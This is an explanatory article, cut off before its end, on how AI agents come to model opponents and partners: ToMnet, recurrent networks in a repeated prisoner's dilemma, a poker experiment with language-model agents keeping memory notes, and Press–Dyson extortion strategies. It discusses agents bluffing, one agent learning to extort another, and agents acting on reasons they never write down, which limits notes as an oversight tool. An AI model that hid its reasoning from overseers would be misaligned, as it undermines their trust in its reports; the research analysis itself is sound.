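# How AI agents come to model and adapt to one another without being designed to

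## What it means for a social ability to arise from interaction

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment and observes the results. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Others are smaller networks trained on a single game or task by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. When such agents interact repeatedly, for example in poker or a cooperative cooking video game, the outcome for each depends on what the others do. Some then begin to act as if they had learned how the others behave. They describe a rival's habits, predict its next move, or change their own play to take advantage of it. In several reported cases, nobody had built a component for this.

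Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from, and part of the disagreement is about words. "It arose from interaction" can describe an ability that appears within one match or one that took millions of training games to develop. "Nobody designed it" has at least three meanings, and a system can fit one but not another.

### How an agent carries anything from one encounter to the next

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between calls. The model becomes an agent when it is placed in a harness, which is ordinary code that controls what the model reads and what happens to its output.

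Before each move in a hundred-round match, the harness assembles a text called the context, which holds the rules, any instructions and the record of play so far. The model reads it and returns a move. The harness passes the move to the game, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer text. The model seems like one continuous player only because the harness resends the record each time. Contexts have a maximum length, so in a long series the harness must cut or compress old material. If it discards the record when the match ends, the model starts the next match with no record of the previous one, even against the same opponent.

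An agent with persistent memory can write notes about another agent to a file, such as "folds when raised", and read them the next time they meet. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

An agent can change in two different ways. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour caused by what the model has read so far, with its weights fixed. It is lost if the context and the agent's notes are erased. Weight training changes the weights themselves, so the agent carries the change into every later match, against every opponent.

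The two kinds of change can also combine. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks over many matches of a simple game. Weight training taught the networks to adjust to an unfamiliar opponent within a match, during which their weights stayed fixed. Saying that an agent picked up an ability by playing therefore explains little unless we also say which kind of change took place.

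### Opponent models and theory of mind

An opponent model is an agent's representation of how another agent will behave. In cooperative tasks it is usually called a partner model. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines it broadly as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or the class of player it belongs to. The model can be simple. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats the frequencies as the other's strategy.

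Theory of mind is a more demanding ability. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term for the ability to attribute mental states such as purpose, knowledge and belief to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff recognised that this result alone did not show that Sarah attributed mental states, since an animal that had met similar problems might just be completing a familiar sequence. Much the same doubt applies to language models, because their training text contains many such sequences.

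Attributions can nest. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and estimate that people can comfortably handle about four steps. When the nested belief is about oneself (what does my opponent expect *me* to do?), this is called recursive modelling. A program can do this explicitly by simulating the other agent's reasoning, including that agent's simulation of the program's own reasoning, and so on to a fixed depth, where it uses a crude guess, such as equal odds for every move. More depth does not always help. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of human play that found an average depth of 1.5, and experiments with artificial players that found no significant benefit beyond depth two.

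A prediction is useful only if the agent acts on it. A best response is the choice that earns the most against a given behaviour of the other players. An agent may correctly predict what an opponent will do and still fail to find the best response, and this distinction matters a good deal for language models.

### A worked example: tit-for-tat or a coin

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for showing all of this. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

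| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Defection no longer always earns more in a repeated game, where the same players face the same choice many times and can base their moves on earlier rounds.

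Suppose the agent knows that its opponent is one of two types. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The coin-flipper cooperates or defects at random with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Before play, the agent assigns each type a probability of one half.

Leave the opening round out of the count, since it offers no earlier move to copy. In each of the next four rounds, the opponent does what the agent did in the round before. Tit-for-tat would do this with certainty. The coin-flipper would do it by luck, with probability 1/2 each time, so 1/16 for all four. Bayes' rule weighs each type by its prior probability times the probability it gave to what happened:

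P(tit-for-tat) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/16) = 16/17

The probability rises through 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 to about 94 per cent. A single failure to copy would have reduced it to zero, because tit-for-tat always copies.

The best responses to the two types are opposites. Nothing the agent does affects the coin-flipper's next move, so each round is a separate game. Defecting earns an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points and cooperating earns only (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the agent should always defect. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, steady defection earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, and alternating between the two earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. In a long match, the agent should therefore cooperate (except in the final round, if it knows which round that is). The correct strategy earns 3 points a round against either opponent. Mistaking tit-for-tat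 for a coin-flipper loses about 2 points a round, and the reverse mistake loses 1.5.

At 16/17, if the agent has to pick one of the two policies for the rest of a long match, it can expect about 2.9 a round from cooperating and about 1.1 from defecting.

Bayes' rule compares only the types on the list, a weakness that carries over to far more elaborate systems. Albrecht and Stone warn that all the probability can settle on one model that is still badly wrong. If the agent cooperated throughout those rounds, an opponent that cooperates unconditionally would have produced the same record as tit-for-tat, and the best response to that opponent is to defect for 5 points a round. To tell the two apart, the agent must defect once. Against tit-for-tat, it would lose only one point by doing so, scoring 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. But testing an opponent can also change how it behaves for the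 rest of the match, since one that never forgives a defection would never cooperate again.

In real experiments, learners face a wider range of opponents. Weis and colleagues drew many of their training opponents from a space defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat and the coin-flipper are two points in that space. The networks received no label identifying their opponent, only the record of play.

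### Systems with a built-in opponent model

For most of the subject's history, anyone who wanted an agent to make this sort of inference built that ability into it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known neural network version, the ToMnet, which has three parts. A character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises what sort of agent it is. A mental state net does the same for the current episode. A prediction net uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next, which objects it will pick up and where it will go. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on the behaviour of simulated agents moving around small grid mazes, and scored it on its predictions.

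The ToMnet is an observer with no moves or stakes of its own, so it never has to choose a best response. Later builders included a ToMnet in agents that do play. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a system for cooperative teams that uses one to infer what teammates intend.

Even here, the network learned some things that its designers had not planned. In one experiment, objects in the maze sometimes swapped places while the observed agent could not see them, so the agent went on acting on an outdated picture. Although the training objective covered only behaviour, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the ToMnet's predictions came to allow for agents being wrong about the world. In another experiment, the network's summaries separated one population of agents into two groups that the researchers had not known existed. The groups turned out to follow walls in opposite directions. The researchers had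 designed a place for an opponent model and a training objective that encouraged the network to form one, but the network learned the model's contents from the data.

### Three senses of "not designed"

The ToMnet helps clarify what people mean when they report that an ability emerged by itself. They may mean that the system has no dedicated component for modelling others, that no training objective rewarded it for predicting them, or that nobody told it to try. In practice, a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

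In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent without a component or an objective designed for modelling partners. The agent was a generic network with a memory state, and it learned a cooperative cooking game from the task reward alone. They explicitly contrast this approach with that of Rabinowitz and colleagues. The agent's memory state still came to contain information about how fast each partner worked. The researchers did shape the conditions, though, by choosing a varied set of partners and letting the agent decide which job its partner did. When they removed the agent's control over its partner's job, the information became much weaker.

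Weis and colleagues ran two versions of their experiment with different training objectives. One version learns only from reward. The other also trains a network to predict the whole record of a match (actions, observations and rewards), then uses that network to simulate how the game might continue. Predicting the record includes predicting the opponent, so this version is trained to predict its opponent even though it has no separate component for doing so. Both versions ended up cooperating, and the reward-only result is decent evidence that the prediction objective was not essential in this game.

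When the agents are language models, their instructions are the main reason to doubt that an ability arose from interaction. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports that its poker agents kept notes on one another unprompted, but according to its methods section, the agents without strategy guidance were told to play poker and "track opponents".

| System | Component for modelling others | Trained to predict others | Told to do it |
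|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Takes no instructions |
| Cooking agent (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | No | No | Takes no instructions |
| Reward-only version (Weis and colleagues) | No | No | Takes no instructions |
| Predictive version (Weis and colleagues) | No separate one | Yes, as part of the match record | Takes no instructions |
| Poker agents without strategy guidance (Lin and Hou) | No, though some had a notes file | Not in the experiment | Yes |

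None of these systems is a language model that clearly passes all three tests. The small networks pass the instruction test only because they cannot read. For a language model, even the middle column is unclear, because its original training consists of predicting text, and a lot of text is about what people did, wanted and thought of each other. The training objective does not explicitly include predicting other agents, but a model that predicts such text well has practised something close to it.

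An opponent model is also harder to find when an agent has no separate component for it. Albrecht and Stone distinguish explicit models, which produce a prediction that anyone can inspect, from implicit ones, in which information about the other agent is part of the process that chooses actions. Researchers have to infer the presence of an implicit model from behaviour or search for it in the network's internal activations.

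### Four explanations and two open questions

Four views of where these abilities come from are in play:

- Repeated play with memory is enough. Give an ordinary language model somewhere to keep notes and let it play for long enough, and opponent models appear.
- Training against varied partners produces them, because an agent that meets many kinds of partner earns more if it can work out which kind it is facing.
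- The knowledge was already in the training data, and play merely gives the model an occasion to use it.
- The ability is partly an appearance: agents describe and predict others well, but the appearance fails once someone tests separately whether they act on their predictions.

Some of these explanations are compatible, so more than one may hold for the same agent. They differ most clearly on two questions. The first is what memory adds. Notes might create the ability, supply facts to an ability the model already had, or improve what an agent writes about its opponents without improving how it plays. The second is whether a group's behavior follows from that of its members. If it does, a developer can learn most of what matters by testing agents one at a time.

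## The poker experiment and the claim that memory and play are enough

The claim that memory and play are enough rests mainly on one experiment. In April 2026, Lin and Hou reported that language-model agents playing poker wrote increasingly elaborate descriptions of one another, but only at tables where they could keep a notes file. They concluded that memory is "both necessary and sufficient" for behaviour resembling theory of mind.

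Poker suits the question because knowledge of the other players is worth money. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares five others, which the dealer turns over in stages called the flop, the turn and the river. Players bet at each stage, and anyone who won't match a bet must fold, giving up the hand, so a player with poor cards can still win if everyone else folds. An agent with a worthless hand might bet 50 chips into a pot of 100. If the opponent folds 60 per cent of the time, the bluff earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 chips on average. Against an opponent who folds 30 per cent of the time, the same bluff loses an average of 5 chips.

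### Three copies of one model at a table

All three players at each table ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Each player was a separate instance of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness that lets a model use files and tools. The players sent their moves to a server that ran the game. Each session lasted 100 hands.

Lin and Hou varied whether the agents had memory and whether they received poker advice. In half the sessions, the agents had a memory file they could read and rewrite between hands. In the other half, their instructions prohibited creating or opening any files. Half the sessions in each group also included advice about betting odds, position at the table and which starting hands to play. Each of the four conditions had five sessions, for a total of 20 sessions and roughly 6,000 hands, counting each agent's hands separately. The researchers cleared the agents'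 folders between sessions, so the "persistent" memory lasted for only one session.

To measure what the agents had learned about each other, Lin and Hou took snapshots of the memory files and had Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that was playing, grade each one on a six-level scale:

| Level | What the notes contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing about a specific opponent | A file of general poker advice |
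| 1, statistical | How often an opponent does something | "folds 30%" |
| 2, behavioural | A trait | "aggressive player" |
| 3, predictive | An if-then prediction | "when he checks turn after betting flop, he's likely weak" |
| 4, strategic | A plan that rests on the opponent's habits | "raise wide because he folds to aggression" |
| 5, recursive | The opponent's view of the agent itself | "He's adapted to my 3-bets so I need to flat more" |

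To check is to decline to bet, a 3-bet is a re-raise, and to flat is to call without raising. When a note fell between two levels, the grader chose the lower one. A snapshot's overall level was the highest it reached for any opponent.

### The case for the claim

Agents with memory reached Levels 3 to 5, while agents without it stayed at Level 0 in every session. Poker advice didn't change the levels, which suggests the ability didn't depend on expert instruction.

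The agents' play also seemed to differ. Lin and Hou counted cases of deception based on a model of the opponent, such as bluffing a particular player because the agent believes that player folds too easily. These occurred in 18.2 and 11.6 per cent of hands in the two conditions with memory, and never in the two without. Agents with memory also followed a standard tight-aggressive strategy less closely, matching it in 67 per cent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for those without. Lin and Hou interpret this as departing from textbook strategy to exploit particular opponents, as good human players do.

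A model that keeps nothing between calls can't build up evidence about anyone. With a file, an agent might write that a rival folds often, read that note twenty hands later, notice that the folds come mostly after a check, and write a more specific note that includes a plan. Nobody had trained the model on this task or added a component for it. The experiment also used a live game, whereas most earlier tests of theory of mind in language models used short written stories followed by a question.

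As a check, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, regraded 127 of the snapshots, and its grades largely matched Claude's, with a weighted kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Every disagreement was between neighbouring levels. Because two language models might share a bias, Lin and Hou also wrote a simple classifier based only on keywords and phrase patterns. Its kappa against Claude's grades was 0.44, and it came within one level of them 88 per cent of the time.

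### What p = 0.008 can and cannot establish

Lin and Hou report p = 0.008 for the difference in levels. They were right to compare whole sessions instead of single hands, because hands at the same table influence one another, but this leaves only five values on each side of the comparison.

Their Mann–Whitney test ranks the ten sessions by score and calculates how often a random relabelling would separate the groups at least as cleanly. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten sessions "memory", and only two separate the groups completely, with memory taking either the top five places or the bottom five. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with five sessions per group is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 1.0, reflects the same complete separation, since every session with memory scored higher than every session without. Both figures depend only on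 the order of the scores, so they don't measure how wide the gap was.

Lin and Hou did not correct for running several tests, saying that they had planned the analyses and predicted the direction of the effects. The choice matters with so few sessions. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With seven tests, the threshold is about 0.007, and even a perfect separation of five sessions from five would not be significant.

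Two reported p-values are lower than the floor, and both come from comparisons of deception that pooled hands across sessions. Grounded deception occurred only in the conditions with memory (p < 0.001), and agents with poker advice deceived more precisely than agents without it (p = 0.004). Lin and Hou acknowledge that hands within a session aren't fully independent, but they argue that the conclusion doesn't depend on how the hands are related because the ten sessions without memory contained no grounded deception. That is a reasonable answer for the memory comparison, but it doesn't help with the effect of poker advice, where both rates are above zero and one or two unusual tables could account for the gap.

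### Could an agent without a file have scored above zero?

A more serious problem is that the agents without memory apparently couldn't score above Level 0, which means no opponent-specific content. The graders read memory files, but these agents had instructions not to write any, and Lin and Hou's audit after the runs confirmed that they had left none.

The number of snapshots also suggests that nearly everything the graders read came from agents with memory files. Lin and Hou graded 2,950 snapshots. One per agent per hand would give about 3,000 for the ten sessions with memory and about 6,000 for all twenty. An agent without a file could have reasoned before every bet that a rival folds to aggression and still have scored 0.

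If so, the main result reduces to agents writing notes if and only if they can, which is close to a tautology. The zero result for grounded deception has the same weakness to the extent that the graders looked for the grounding in a file.

The agents without files may still have been able to read earlier hands, because Claude Code normally keeps its running conversation in context. If so, both groups had memory in the ordinary sense, and the experiment compared agents that took notes with agents that didn't.

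The weaker part of the claim is therefore that memory is necessary. This is trivially true if memory means retaining anything about a player's past moves, since no agent could learn that player's habits otherwise. But a notes file is not always necessary, because the small networks of Weis and colleagues adjusted to unfamiliar opponents using only the record of the match.

A fair comparison would give every agent the same history and measure something that all of them produce. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that already does part of this. Language models on the platform play two-player poker in blocks of 100 hands. They get the full text of all earlier hands in the block but no notes file. They also see the opponent's private cards after each hand, which makes habits easier to spot. If Lin and Hou's agents without files had played under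 these conditions, the experiment would have separated the effect of writing notes from the effect of reading earlier hands.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scores how well an agent reads its opponents without using the agent's notes as evidence. Half the score depends on how differently the agent plays against different opponents. For the other half, three judge models from other developers grade the reasoning the agent writes before acting. Full marks for reasoning require a named opponent, an observed tendency and an adjustment to it. The best of seven models, Grok 4, scored 0.46 out of 1. According to the scale's guide, an agent scores 0.5 if it plays the same way against everyone or mentions opponents only in general terms. This result is much less flattering than Levels 3 to 5, but the half based on play is severe, because full marks would require an agent's play against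 one opponent to have nothing in common with its play against another.

### What the levels measure

Agreement between graders shows that the levels are recognisable in the text, but it can't show that a note is true or that the agent used it.

The order of the levels is also questionable. "Folds 30%" is at Level 1, below "aggressive player" at Level 2, yet only the percentage can be used to calculate whether a bluff is worthwhile. A count of an opponent's moves, as in fictitious play, is a valid opponent model. Notes score higher on the scale when they sound like a thoughtful player talking, and language models write such notes well whether or not the content is right.

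The apparent progress over a session has a similar weakness. One sentence about one opponent is enough to set the level of the whole file, and a longer file is more likely to contain such a sentence. The level would therefore tend to rise as the file grows, even if the agent's model of its opponents got no better.

The scores are also inconsistent. Lin and Hou report a maximum level of 3.0, but they also write that agents "frequently" reached Level 5. Averaging may explain the discrepancy, because their summary figures are means calculated for each session, but then 3.0 is not a maximum in the usual sense.

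The figures for standard strategy avoid most of these problems, because agents in every condition had to play their cards. The difference between 67 and 79 per cent is real evidence that memory changed behaviour, and the sessions with and without memory did not overlap on this measure either. What the change means is less certain. The standard was a simple chart: raise with the best 15 per cent of starting hands when acting early and the best 25 per cent when acting late, and fold everything else. That chart suits a full table. With three players, as Lin and Hou point out, good play means entering roughly 45 to 55 per cent of hands. An agent that departed from the chart by playing more hands would have been moving towards sound strategy, and a note such as "play looser at this table" would be enough to cause this, without a model of any particular opponent. Lin and Hou accept that the chart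 is a conservative norm and suggest instead using a strategy computed by counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method behind the strongest poker programs, which comes close to play that no opponent can exploit.

### The instruction to track opponents

Lin and Hou say the behaviour arose "without explicit training or prompting". But the agents given no poker advice, which are the main evidence that expertise isn't needed, were instructed to "track opponents".

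Agents with and without memory files were both told to track their opponents, so that instruction can't explain the difference between them. But it undermines the idea that nobody asked the agents to model their opponents. Notes about opponents are the obvious thing for an agent to write when it has been told to track them and given a file with "poker-memory" in its name.

This still differs from a fully designed system. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) describes a GPT-4 card player whose makers wrote theory of mind into its planning prompts. It beat some traditional game-playing algorithms without special training. Lin and Hou's two words gave much less guidance. They didn't specify what a profile should contain or include any instruction to consider how a rival sees the agent. The Level 5 notes are therefore more surprising than the Level 1 notes. Even so, poker writing is full of remarks about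 opponents who have adjusted to one's raises, and Lin and Hou grant that the model had probably been trained on a good deal of it. They describe their manipulation as controlling strategy guidance, not poker knowledge. Dropping the phrase and giving the file a neutral name would be a simple way to test how much the prompt contributed.

### Whether the notes were any good

Notes about opponents are useful only if they are right. When Lin and Hou checked the agents' labels for their opponents against actual play, 55.4 per cent were correct, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.50). The sample must have been small (31 correct out of 56 would give these figures), so the labels may still be modestly better than guessing. A before-and-after comparison was also not significant (p = 0.26).

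Part of the explanation may be that the players differed little. All three were the same model with the same instructions, so they started with the same habits, and any difference between them over the first few dozen hands was mostly luck. Suppose an opponent folds to bluffs half the time. Over ten bluffs, it has about a one in six chance of folding three times or fewer. An agent that then writes "folds 30%" will stop making a bluff that would have earned 25 chips on average at the stakes of the earlier example. Real differences could develop later as each agent's notes changed its play in different ways, but 100 hands is a short time for that to happen and for the others to notice.

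Playing against copies also makes correct notes hard to interpret. An agent can predict a copy of itself by considering what it would do in the same position, without learning anything from the copy's behaviour. Using different models as opponents, or simple programs whose habits the researchers had set in advance, would remove this problem and provide a correct answer to check each note against.

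Lin and Hou found no significant differences in chips won, but their design could hardly have produced any. All three agents at a table were in the same condition, and chips only move between players, so the average player breaks even in every condition, however good the notes are. To measure how much notes help an agent win chips, an experimenter would have to seat an agent with notes against agents without them.

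Even then, 500 hands per condition would be far too few. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every pair of models play 20,000 hands, and dealt each sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped so that both players got the same cards. After 180,000 hands against nine opponents, the 95 per cent interval for one mid-ranked model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, still ran from 0 to 12 big blinds won per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so at 500 hands the interval would extend more than 100 big blinds either side of the estimate. The best model in the tournament, GPT-5.2, won an average of 47 big blinds per 100 hands. The comparison is rough because those were two-player games, but an experiment of Lin and Hou's size would probably fail to detect an advantage from notes even if that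 advantage were as large as the gap between the best model and the average one.

### The nearest thing to a replication

Singla and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment. They put seven models from different developers at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands, and each agent could rewrite a notebook after every hand. The study can address whether notes from earlier play help, but not whether opponent models arise unprompted, because the memory prompt included instructions to store opponent profiles and ways to exploit them, and suggested categories. The harness also supplied running statistics on how often each player entered pots and raised.

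For that, they took three of the models and ran ten short sessions of ten hands in two versions, with the same deals. In one version the agents began with a summary from an earlier tournament, and in the other with a blank notebook. Average chips won or lost per session were:

| Model | With earlier notes | Blank start | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.099 |
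| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.087 |

None of the differences is significant. Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 uses old notes as a starting point, while Kimi K2 relies on them too heavily and adjusts too little to current play. That is plausible, but there is little data to support it. If the three models shared tables, their results also aren't independent, because any chips GPT-5.4 gained came from other players. Still, two of the three models did worse with notes. If a memory file and play were enough for useful opponent modelling, we would expect at least most of the models to do better with notes.

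### Notes as a window on an agent's beliefs

Lin and Hou also claim that their agents' opponent models are readable. The models are in plain English, so anyone can open the file and read what an agent believes about the others. This is true wherever the ability to model opponents comes from, and it would be valuable for oversight because an implicit opponent model is much harder to find.

Notes have one advantage over explanations an agent gives after the fact. The agent rereads its notes before later decisions, so they are an input to its behaviour as well as a report on it. But an agent can write down a belief it didn't infer from evidence, and it can act on considerations it never wrote down.

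Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested how far such reports can be trusted, using negotiations in which they knew the right answers. Two agents bargained over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth to it. The conversations looked competent, and 96 per cent ended in a deal. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked each agent what its partner had wanted most. The agents were right 51.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Their average confidence was almost the same when they were wrong (0.52) as when they were right (0.54), so a reader could not have used it to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

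Some of the correct answers came from the model projecting its own preferences onto the partner. Li and colleagues gave an uninvolved model the same negotiation transcript and its own points table, and varied only the table. The model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when their interests matched, but only 51.6 per cent when their interests were opposed. The transcript was identical, so the model must have been projecting to some degree. In a poker game between copies of the same model, projection would often give the right answer, and a grader reading the notes would mistake it for insight into the opponent.

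It is easy to read too much into recursive notes, the top level of Lin and Hou's scale. In the negotiations, agents correctly predicted what their partner would say about them 72.5 per cent of the time, although what the partner said was right only about half the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents follow the conversation much better than they understand each other's minds. A note such as "he thinks I'm bluffing" could likewise come from the record of play, which both agents can see, without much grasp of what the opponent wants or intends.

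In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) could check recursive beliefs exactly, because the opponents were programs playing a two-choice game of hide-and-seek and the researchers could read off what each program expected the language model to do at every step. They asked GPT-5.4, a much newer model than Claude Sonnet 4, to report that expectation from the history of play. Its squared error was about twice what it would have been if the model had answered "50 per cent" every time (0.027 against 0.013). That baseline is hard to beat because the true values stayed fairly close to 50 per cent, but the model's reports added nothing to it. Notes that GPT-5.4 wrote for itself also didn't consistently improve its forecasts of the opponent's next move. This is direct evidence against the idea that memory is enough, though it comes from a much simpler game than poker.

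Even accurate beliefs wouldn't guarantee good play. *Position*, a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, reports that many open-source models predict a partner well but fail to adapt to it. A simple way to test whether an agent relies on its notes is to edit them. If an experimenter changes "folds to aggression" to "never folds" and the agent keeps bluffing that player just as often, the note was not driving its play.

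## How training against varied partners produces partner models

Some agents adjust to their partners without keeping notes. The ability is in their weights, and on one view it came from training against varied partners, which rewards an agent for working out whom it is facing.

The earlier example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a network trains on long matches, half against tit-for-tat and half against the coin-flipper. Always defecting earns it an average of about 2 points a round, and always cooperating earns 2.25. If it uses the first few rounds to identify its opponent and then plays the best response, it earns close to 3 against both. Reinforcement learning should therefore push the network towards using the record of past moves to tell its opponents apart.

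By the same arithmetic, the pressure to model opponents should vanish when they all play tit-for-tat, because a network that always cooperates already earns 3. It should also vanish when every opponent comes with a label, because the network can learn one policy per label without inferring anything.

The two main experiments behind this view used small recurrent networks, not language models. A recurrent network updates a memory state after each step, and in both experiments that state held 128 numbers.

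### A pool of learners and fixed strategies

In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google trained networks on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The payoffs were lower than those in the earlier table (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator when only one defects), but the dilemma is the same. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which opponent it faced. The researchers created each fixed strategy by drawing the five cooperation probabilities described earlier at random between 0 and 1.

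The reward-only version used a standard method, advantage actor-critic, which makes a move more likely when it leads to more reward than the network expected. The predictive version first trains its network to predict the records of 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the agent simulates each option 15 rounds into the future, averages the simulated rewards, and adjusts its own habits accordingly:

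π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

Here x is the record so far and a is a possible move. The term p(a | x) is the probability the network assigns to the agent making that move, Q(x, a) is the average simulated reward, and β sets how strongly reward counts. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The agent follows its own prediction of what it would do, shifted somewhat towards moves with higher average simulated reward.

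Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the shift is small. If the network gives cooperation and defection equal probability, and defection earns 10 points more in the simulations, the odds of defecting rise by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.105. The probability of defecting goes from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The agents then play 20,000 matches with the adjusted policy, and the researchers retrain the network on all the records so far. This cycle runs for 30 phases.

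The opponent's behaviour affects Q because simulated futures must include the opponent's replies. A network that has recognised tit-for-tat will simulate retaliation after a defection, which lowers the value of defecting. Since the agent's predictions shape the play it learns to predict, the process might never settle. Weis and colleagues prove that at least one stable point exists under standard mathematical assumptions, but they do not show whether the agents cooperate there.

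In the experiments they did, in both versions and over ten runs with different random seeds.

### Adapting makes an agent easy to extort

To explain the result, Weis and colleagues built up the process step by step. They first trained a predictive agent against only the random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it moved to the best response within the match. This in-context adaptation is expected from the arithmetic above.

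They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it, in the sense defined in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012). An extorter ties the two players' scores together so that whatever the opponent gains, the extorter gains several times as much.

Press and Dyson give a recipe for the payoffs in the earlier table (5, 3, 1 and 0). For an extortion factor χ, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round are:

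- 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) after both cooperated
- 1 − φ(4χ + 1) after only the extorter cooperated
- φ(χ + 4) after only the opponent cooperated
- 0 after both defected

The number φ can be any value above 0 and up to 1/(4χ + 1). For a factor of 3, the upper limit is 1/13. Setting φ to half of that, 1/26, gives probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The extorter usually rewards cooperation, sometimes takes advantage of it, and never cooperates after mutual defection.

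Against this strategy the long-run average scores always satisfy

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The proof rests on a fact about determinants. Press and Dyson write a weighted sum of the two scores as a determinant in which one column depends only on the extorter's probabilities. The extorter can choose them to make that column match another one. A determinant with two matching columns is zero, so the weighted sum is zero too, whatever the opponent does.

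A case that is easy to check by hand is an opponent that always cooperates. Let c be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. In the long run c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The extorter therefore earns 3 in 7 rounds out of 11 and 5 in the other 4, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. The opponent earns 3 in 7 rounds out of 11 and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.91. These are the scores that Press and Dyson give. The same calculation works for other opponents:

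| Opponent | Extorter's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that looks only for its highest score will move down this table to full cooperation, which is its best response even though the extorter gets nearly twice as much.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. An evolutionary player, as they call it, adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the other player's, and always ends up complying. A player with a theory of mind recognises that the extorter might change its terms, so it may refuse, at a cost to both, in the hope of a better split. Refusal is useless against an extorter that never changes. Human behaviour in the laboratory fits this. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*,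 people played against programs that used extortionate or generous strategies from this family. After some learning, they cooperated about equally with both. Extortion earned more than generosity when the match was long and people knew they were facing a computer, which they had little reason to expect to relent.

Weis and colleagues' frozen agent resembles the evolutionary player. Training against varied partners had taught it to identify an opponent's strategy and find the best response, but had not rewarded it for considering that the opponent might be adjusting to it. The new agent exploited this lack of recursive modeling.

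The extorters' scores depended on the training method. The predictive extorter scored about 0.9 a round and the reward-only extorter about 1.25. The predictive extorter did better than its partner, but slightly worse than if both had cooperated, which gives each player 1 a round. By Press and Dyson's formula, an extorter with a factor of 3 would score about 1.29 against a full cooperator in this game. The reward-only extorter played irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated strategy specific to its victim, not extortion in the textbook sense.

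### How two extorters end up cooperating

Two copies of the extorter worked out above would end in permanent mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. The equation gives the same result, since each player's gain over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) makes a related objection to Press and Dyson, arguing that such strategies do not last in an evolving population.

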